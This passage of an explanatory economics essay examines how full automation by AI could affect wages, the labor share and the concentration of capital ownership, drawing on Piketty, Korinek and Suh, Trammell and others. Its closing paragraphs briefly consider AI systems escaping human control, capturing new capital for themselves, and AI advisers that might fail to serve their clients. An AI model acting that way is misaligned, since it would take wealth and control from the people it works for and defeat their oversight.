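Restrepo also proves that workers as a group end up earning at least as much as before AGI. This differs from the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh because the two models start from different economies. Restrepo's economy has no machines before AGI, so if wages fell below the old level, some workers could withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. In Korinek and Suh, people already work with a lot of capital, which makes their initial wage almost three times the 0.5 they earn after full automation.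 That 0.5 is exactly what a worker without any machines would earn. Workers who withdrew from today's economy would need farms, factories and power plants, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if production needs other scarce resources, though he expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy.

### What work might stay human

All these results would change if people kept even a few essential tasks. If 1 percent of tasks stayed human forever in Korinek and Suh's model, labor would still receive 48 percent of income once investors had built all the capital they wanted, more than 1,900 times the initial stock. Machines would do everything else so cheaply that the few human tasks would account for nearly half of all costs.

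Societies may forbid or refuse the automation of some work, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers, even after machines can do it equally well. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs." They also calculate that, in the 20-year scenario, a government seeking the fastest wage growth would let automation run freely until year 14 and then limit it to 9 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Wages would keep rising, but the country would eventually forgo nearly all the output it could have had.

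That growing cost is the main reason to doubt that such limits would last. Korinek expects that laws requiring human doctors or company officers will loosen as people come to trust machines, and he thinks demand for human care and companionship may decline as the alternatives improve. In a June 2026 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell called legal protections for human work transitional, because political systems run by AI would probably outcompete the others. That prediction is a guess about politics, and a country that valued human judges enough could keep paying for them.

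Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, made a different case in the same conversation, arguing that people may want a human to provide a service even when a machine could do it equally well. His main example is a doctor who leaves the paperwork and most of the diagnosis to AI but still sits down with the patient to explain the result. As automation makes other things cheap, people may spend more of their money on such services, just as they shifted their spending from goods to services when factories became productive.

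If machines made everything except human services from start to finish, the labor share would be the fraction of all spending, including investment, that went to human work. An economy that consumed half its income and spent a fifth of that half on human services would have a labor share of 10 percent. For the share to stay near today's level, people would have to tire of machine-made things faster than machines multiplied them, and the machines' owners would have to spend much of their income on human services instead of on more machines.

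Trammell told Patel that he thinks this unlikely, though possible. He argued that people keep inventing new things to buy. A Mongolian economist centuries ago might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, yogurt and yurts and would spend the rest of their wealth on singers, but singers still receive a negligible share. Some rich people also seem never to have enough capital, and if they save more than others, what the economy produces will increasingly depend on their preferences. Imas replied that most people accumulate wealth to spend it or to win admiration, but conceded that a few exceptions might be enough.

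History is a limited guide because no good has yet been completely automated. Trammell pointed out that labor still receives about half the value of American computers and electronics, counting the work of all the suppliers. The evidence from spending on computing is mixed. That spending has long been falling as a share of the economy even as the number of transistors has grown enormously, which fits Imas's account, but renting Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip, now costs more than it did three years ago.

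Restrepo responds to the case for human work by asking whether the economy can grow without it. He calls a type of work a bottleneck if growth is impossible without either more of it or an unlimited rise in its price. Energy and logistics are probably bottlenecks. As computing expands, the price of any bottleneck work that people still do rises until it is worth automating, so machines eventually do all of it. People may keep supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, but only because it pays too little to justify using computing for it. Such jobs could last indefinitely without raising wages or maintaining the labor share.

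This answer assumes that enough computing can make up for any lack of human touch. Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a team of superhuman experts were available at any hour. If a patient would insist at any price, no amount of computing could replace the therapist, so it would no longer limit the therapist's wage. Imas has some evidence that people care who made a thing. In an experiment with real money, participants paid much more for a unique art print by a person than for one by AI. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell sharply, but the price of the AI print did not change. A preference that depends so much on exclusivity may support some artists, but it would be hard to sustain a whole labor market on it.

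## How ownership of capital becomes more concentrated

If nobody earned wages, incomes would be as unequal as the ownership of capital. Some economists also argue that ownership itself would become increasingly concentrated. They usually start from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which compared r, the yearly return on capital, with g, the yearly growth rate of the economy.

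### Piketty on fortunes and on the capital share

Piketty argued that when the return on capital (r) exceeds the economy's growth rate (g), the fortune of a family that reinvests enough of its return grows faster than the economy, so inherited wealth grows relative to income from work. He made a separate claim about the share of all income that goes to capital.

His claim about the capital share starts from saving. Each year people add s times their income to the capital stock, where s is the saving rate after they have replaced worn-out machines and buildings. The stock keeps pace with the economy when this addition equals g times the stock, which happens when capital is worth s/g years of income. It follows that

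capital share = r × s/g.

If people save 10 percent of their income and the economy grows by 2 percent a year, the capital stock settles at five times annual income. At a return of 5 percent, its owners receive 25 percent of all income. If growth slows to 1 percent, the stock settles at ten times annual income. The effect on the capital share depends on how much the larger stock lowers the return, which in turn depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor.

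| σ | Return after capital doubles relative to income | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 3.15% | 31.5% |

Accumulation raises the capital share only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is above 1. Piketty (2015), in *About Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, accepts this for the standard model with a single good, but does not think it explains the rise in the capital share in recent decades. He puts more weight on house prices, energy and changes in bargaining power, and leaves open whether robots will matter later.

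Critics have disputed Piketty's claim about the capital share. Trammell, who wrote his essay with Patel in December 2025, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital in the United States does not easily replace labor. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, whereas Piketty's claim requires them to have larger ones.

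Matthew Rognlie objected that Piketty's evidence from Britain and France depended on housing and on the treatment of depreciation. Without housing, and with depreciation and price changes properly counted, the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions there during the twentieth century. Depreciation matters because owners keep only what remains after replacing worn-out capital. If the return before depreciation falls from 10 to 8 percent and depreciation takes 5 percentage points, the owners' return falls from 5 to 3 percent, so a 20 percent drop before depreciation becomes a 40 percent drop after it.

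Per Krusell and Anthony Smith objected to the assumption that the net saving rate, s, stays constant as growth slows. With growth near zero, people would have to devote almost all of their output to replacing and adding capital, which nobody does. If they instead save a constant fraction of output before depreciation, the ratio of capital to output settles at that fraction divided by the sum of the growth rate, g, and the depreciation rate. With depreciation of 5 percent, a fall in growth from 2 to 1 percent then raises the ratio by only 17 percent instead of doubling it.

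These objections are much weaker under full automation. With Korinek and Suh's values, the return on capital (r) is 40 percent, the growth rate (g) is 18 percent and people save 45 percent of their income after depreciation, so the capital share is 0.40 × 0.45/0.18, or 100 percent. Capital is worth 2.5 years of income, slightly less than at the start of their simulations. The capital share reaches 100 percent because new machines no longer need workers, so the return stays high however many machines there are. Trammell can therefore think that Piketty is probably right about the future even though he was wrong about the past.

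### Why r > g is not enough

Even a very large gap between r and g doesn't by itself make the rich richer relative to everyone else. Piketty (2015), in *Putting Distribution Back at the Center of Economics*, calls it a common simplification of his book that wealth inequality must grow forever because r exceeds g. In the standard model of saving, r is greater than g even if everyone owns exactly the same amount. The return settles at

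r = ρ + ηg

where ρ is impatience and η is risk aversion, 4 percent and 2 in Korinek and Suh's model. When the economy grows by 2 percent a year, r is 8 percent and the gap is 6 points. At their full-automation growth rate of 18 percent, r is 40 percent and the gap is 22 points.

If everyone has the same preferences and earns the same return, everyone's consumption grows by 18 percent a year, so someone who consumes ten times as much as a neighbor will still do so in fifty years. The consumption of people who had counted on wages falls relative to others' when they learn that those wages will vanish, but after that the ratios stay fixed.

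Capital therefore becomes more concentrated only if people differ in how much they save, what return they earn or what they inherit. Fast growth makes these differences matter more. To keep pace with the economy, a family that lives off its capital must reinvest a fraction of its return equal to the growth rate divided by the rate of return (g/r). In this example, that fraction rises from 25 to 45 percent. If the family spends its whole return instead, its wealth relative to the economy halves in about four years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent growth.

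Piketty's argument depends on differences between families. Some have many children and must divide the inheritance, some make bad investments, and some like to spend. Because families keep gaining and losing wealth, inequality settles at a finite level, but that level rises steeply with r − g, the gap between the return on capital and the economy's growth rate. In one of his simulations, widening the gap from 2 to 3 percentage points raises the top 1 percent's share of all wealth from 20 to 30 percent, as in Europe or the United States today, to 50 to 60 percent, as in Europe before the First World War.

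Piketty does not think the gap between the return on capital and the growth rate (r − g) explains everything. He attributes most of the rise in top American incomes between 1980 and 2010 to pay, especially that of managers, and gives institutions and political shocks a major role in the twentieth century. In *The Rise and Decline of General Laws of Capitalism*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2014) reject the search for general laws of capitalism because they think institutions and technology shape inequality in ways that no formula captures. They also found little evidence that r − g explains the history of top incomes. Their work is a good reason to distrust mechanical forecasts, but their data come from economies in which most people lived on wages, which may not be true of an economy with advanced AI.

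### How a single fortune grows

Meade had already worked out in 1964 why wages matter for the distribution of wealth. He wrote the yearly growth rate of a fortune as

k = S(E + VK)/K

where K is the fortune, V the return on it, E the owner's earnings from work and S the fraction of total income that the owner saves. Suppose two people each earn 20 a year from work. One owns 100 and the other owns 10,000, and the richer one both saves more and earns a higher return.

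| Fortune | Saving rate | Return | Growth with earnings of 20 | Growth without earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 7% | 1.44% | 1.4% |

While both owners have earnings from work, the small fortune grows faster and slowly catches up, even though its owner saves less and gets lower returns. If both lose those earnings, the large fortune grows faster and the gap widens every year. The loss barely affects the large fortune, because earnings were less than 3 percent of its owner's income.

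Meade thought earnings were the basic reason wealth inequality does not grow without limit. If someone who owns nothing saves any of their wage, their wealth grows infinitely fast in proportional terms, while a very rich person's salary adds almost nothing to their fortune. Returns increase inequality because large owners get better advice and can spread their risks, though he doubted that multimillionaires earned higher returns than millionaires. He was unsure how saving affects inequality, because people with high incomes can afford to save more, but people who already own a lot have less reason to.

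Marriage and inheritance also change the distribution of wealth. The rich tend to marry each other, which helps keep large fortunes together. If people married at random, the children of the richest couple would almost certainly marry someone poorer, and large fortunes would shrink with each generation. Meade also noticed that if some families have fewer children for reasons unrelated to money, they gradually become richer than others because they divide their wealth among fewer heirs. Families with few children therefore become more common among the rich.

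### How automation raises the return on wealth

Meade took the returns on large and small fortunes as given, but in the model of Moll and colleagues, automation raises returns. Each year a household has a small chance (4.5 percent in their calibration) of losing its whole fortune, for instance because a business fails or an heir spends everything, and having to start again from its wages. Because households keep losing their fortunes, savers must keep rebuilding the capital stock, and they save fast enough to do so only if the return is high. Automation increases the capital the economy needs relative to wages, so it permanently raises the return savers require.

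A higher return lets lucky households, those that go a long time without a loss, pull further ahead. How far depends on how much the return r exceeds ρ + ηg, the level at which fortunes only keep pace with the economy. Moll and colleagues call this excess the return gap. With Korinek and Suh's values, the gap is zero both before full automation (8 − 4 − 4) and after it (40 − 4 − 36), so ownership did not become more concentrated in that case even though r exceeded g by 22 points.

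In the simplest version of the model, where everyone earns the same wage and the same return, the richest fraction x of the population receives x^(1 − a) of all income, where a is the capital share after depreciation. If the capital share is 20 percent, the richest 1 percent receive only 2.5 percent of income, far less than in reality. They receive 10 percent if it is 50 percent, 40 percent if it is 80 percent, and 79 percent if it is 95 percent. As the capital share approaches 100 percent, so does the income share of any top group, however small. Moll and colleagues do not take their formula that far, and an economy would need a long time to reach these levels. But the formula suggests that the finite limit on inequality in Piketty's account depends on people being able to rebuild their wealth from wages.

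For their main results, they add investment risk and let only some households own businesses, which brings inequality in the model close to actual American inequality. They then ask what would have happened if automation of routine jobs had caused the whole decline in the American labor share between 1980 and 2014.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share | 34.5% | 42.8% |
| Return gap, in points per year | 4.0 | 5.2 |
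| Tail index of incomes (higher is more unequal) | 0.54 | 0.65 |

In the model, the tail index, which measures how concentrated the highest incomes are, rises about 70 percent as much as it does in the American data. Incomes in the lower half of the distribution fall by 5 to 10 percent because of lower wages, while incomes of the top 0.1 percent rise by 55 percent because of income from capital. At the top, people with modest wages and very large fortunes replace people with high wages.

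The data partly support this account. Although interest rates on safe assets have fallen since 1980, Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on the wealth of the richest Americans has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points and the return gap by 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. But higher markups or lower taxes on capital would affect the top in the same way, so automation may not be the cause. The model also produces change far too slowly, since inequality rose within about three decades, and it understates how much pay contributed to inequality at the top.

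### Who owns capital now

Trammell puts the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and at 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

He expects the inequality that matters under full automation to be even higher, because different people own different kinds of capital. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. A cheap house doesn't help make robots, chips or energy, and in a city much of its value comes from being near other people's work. Company shares stand to gain more from automation, and their ownership is much more concentrated.

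| Americans, by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

The Gini coefficient for stock ownership is probably well over 0.9. Ownership of AI startups is even more concentrated, since most people cannot buy shares in private companies. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Trammell links this increase to the growing importance of technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. Only large investors can study a secretive company before they buy, so the company raises less money by listing on the stock exchange. If wealth became extremely concentrated, companies would have even less reason to list, because ordinary savers would have little to invest.

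Ordinary shareholders are less excluded than they appear to be. They own part of OpenAI through Microsoft, for example. AI could also make private companies easier to value. Trammell thinks the difference in returns may shrink but doubts that it will vanish.

### What would stop newcomers from catching up

From this starting point, Trammell argues, inequality would level off only if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The Gini coefficient of income might then settle at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If some people persistently saved more or earned more on their capital, incomes would keep diverging.

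Growiec and colleagues assume instead that the distribution of each kind of capital stays the same. In their account, inequality rises only because a larger share of income goes to capital and AI, which are more concentrated than skills. Evidence that some households persistently earn higher returns than others counts against this simplifying assumption. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, simulates such differences, with returns varying between households by a standard deviation of five percentage points. They are enough for the top 1 percent to own 24 percent of wealth. Inequality stabilizes at that level because poorer households replace those that die and wage earners keep buying shares.

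Today, young people save part of their wages and buy assets from the old, which moves capital from one generation to the next. Under full automation, they would have no wages to save and would own only what their parents gave them. A child's place in the wealth distribution would then depend on the parents' wealth, how much of it they passed on, and the number of siblings. Founders of new companies also displace old fortunes today, but if the entrepreneurs were AI systems, the profits would go to the systems' owners.

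Families would then have a strong reason to stop their heirs from spending the fortune, and Trammell expects more trusts that forbid it. Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. American law generally requires them to spend 5 percent of their assets a year. A foundation that earned a 40 percent return and spent only the required 5 percent would grow by 35 percent a year in an economy growing by 18 percent.

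Differences in attitudes to risk would also concentrate wealth over time. An investment that either doubles or loses 60 percent each year, with equal chances, gains 20 percent on average. But one good year and one bad year leave its owner with 80 percent of the original sum, so almost everyone who keeps reinvesting everything in it eventually loses nearly all their money. Cautious investors avoid this, but their wealth grows slowly. Over a long enough period, if people save equally and have equal opportunities, nearly all wealth belongs to those who take the amount of risk that maximizes the long-run growth rate of their capital.

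Poor countries would stop catching up with rich ones for much the same reason that individuals would. They have grown faster than rich countries in recent decades because imported machines and methods could make their many workers far more productive. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2021 that this advantage disappears when machines can replace the workers. Income per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital each country started with. Oil and minerals could help some countries, but Trammell estimates that only about 5 percent of world income goes to natural resources, and foreigners own much of the resources in poor countries.

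A country that imports AI could lose ownership of its capital. In Wossnig's simulation, foreign owners collect about an eighth of the country's output as license fees for AI, use part of the money to buy local assets, and eventually hold around 70 percent of its capital stock. The 70 percent figure depends on the size of the fee, which Wossnig assumes, but the problem would arise wherever a country pays large fees abroad and has little to sell in return.

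### Whether today's owners would keep their capital

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson replies that a world in which machines do everything sounds wonderful for everyone. He asks why it should matter who owns the robots if they can meet every material desire. He suspects that the remaining concern is mostly envy, and adds that people who care so much about each other will also keep paying for human work.

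People without wages or capital would need someone to give them a share of output, even if output were so large that a very small share could provide a comfortable living. Abundance would make inequality less harmful, but machines that can make food for everyone still use energy and materials that their owners could put to other uses. Ownership may also affect how much an economy produces. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models an economy in which automation lowers both consumption and the capital stock when few people own its profits, workers struggle to retrain and old equipment quickly becomes obsolete. With broader ownership and more favorable technology, automation raises both. Because Bayraktar changes several assumptions at once, the comparison does not isolate the effect of ownership.

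Thompson's other objection is harder to answer. He finds it implausible that AI could become so capable while humans still controlled it under the property laws of 2025. He thinks people would more likely lose control of such systems altogether, or change their ideas about property if abundance came.

A comment on Trammell's essay develops the point about control, drawing on a post by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. It argues that rapid technological change creates new kinds of capital, and nobody can buy a share of all of them in advance. Whoever understands the new opportunities first gets the best ones, and in an automated economy that would be the AI systems. On this view, the human share of capital would fall toward zero, so the descendants of today's rich would not end up owning most of the world's capital.

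Landowners were the richest people in Britain when the Industrial Revolution began, but much of their wealth and power eventually passed to manufacturers and merchants. Trammell assumes that owners of capital in the AI transition could hire AI advisers to find the new opportunities. That works if the advisers reliably serve their clients and courts still enforce the clients' claims. If either condition fails, being rich at the start offers little protection. As Growiec and colleagues point out, a country's inhabitants would be equally poor whether the gains went to foreign investors or to the AI systems themselves.
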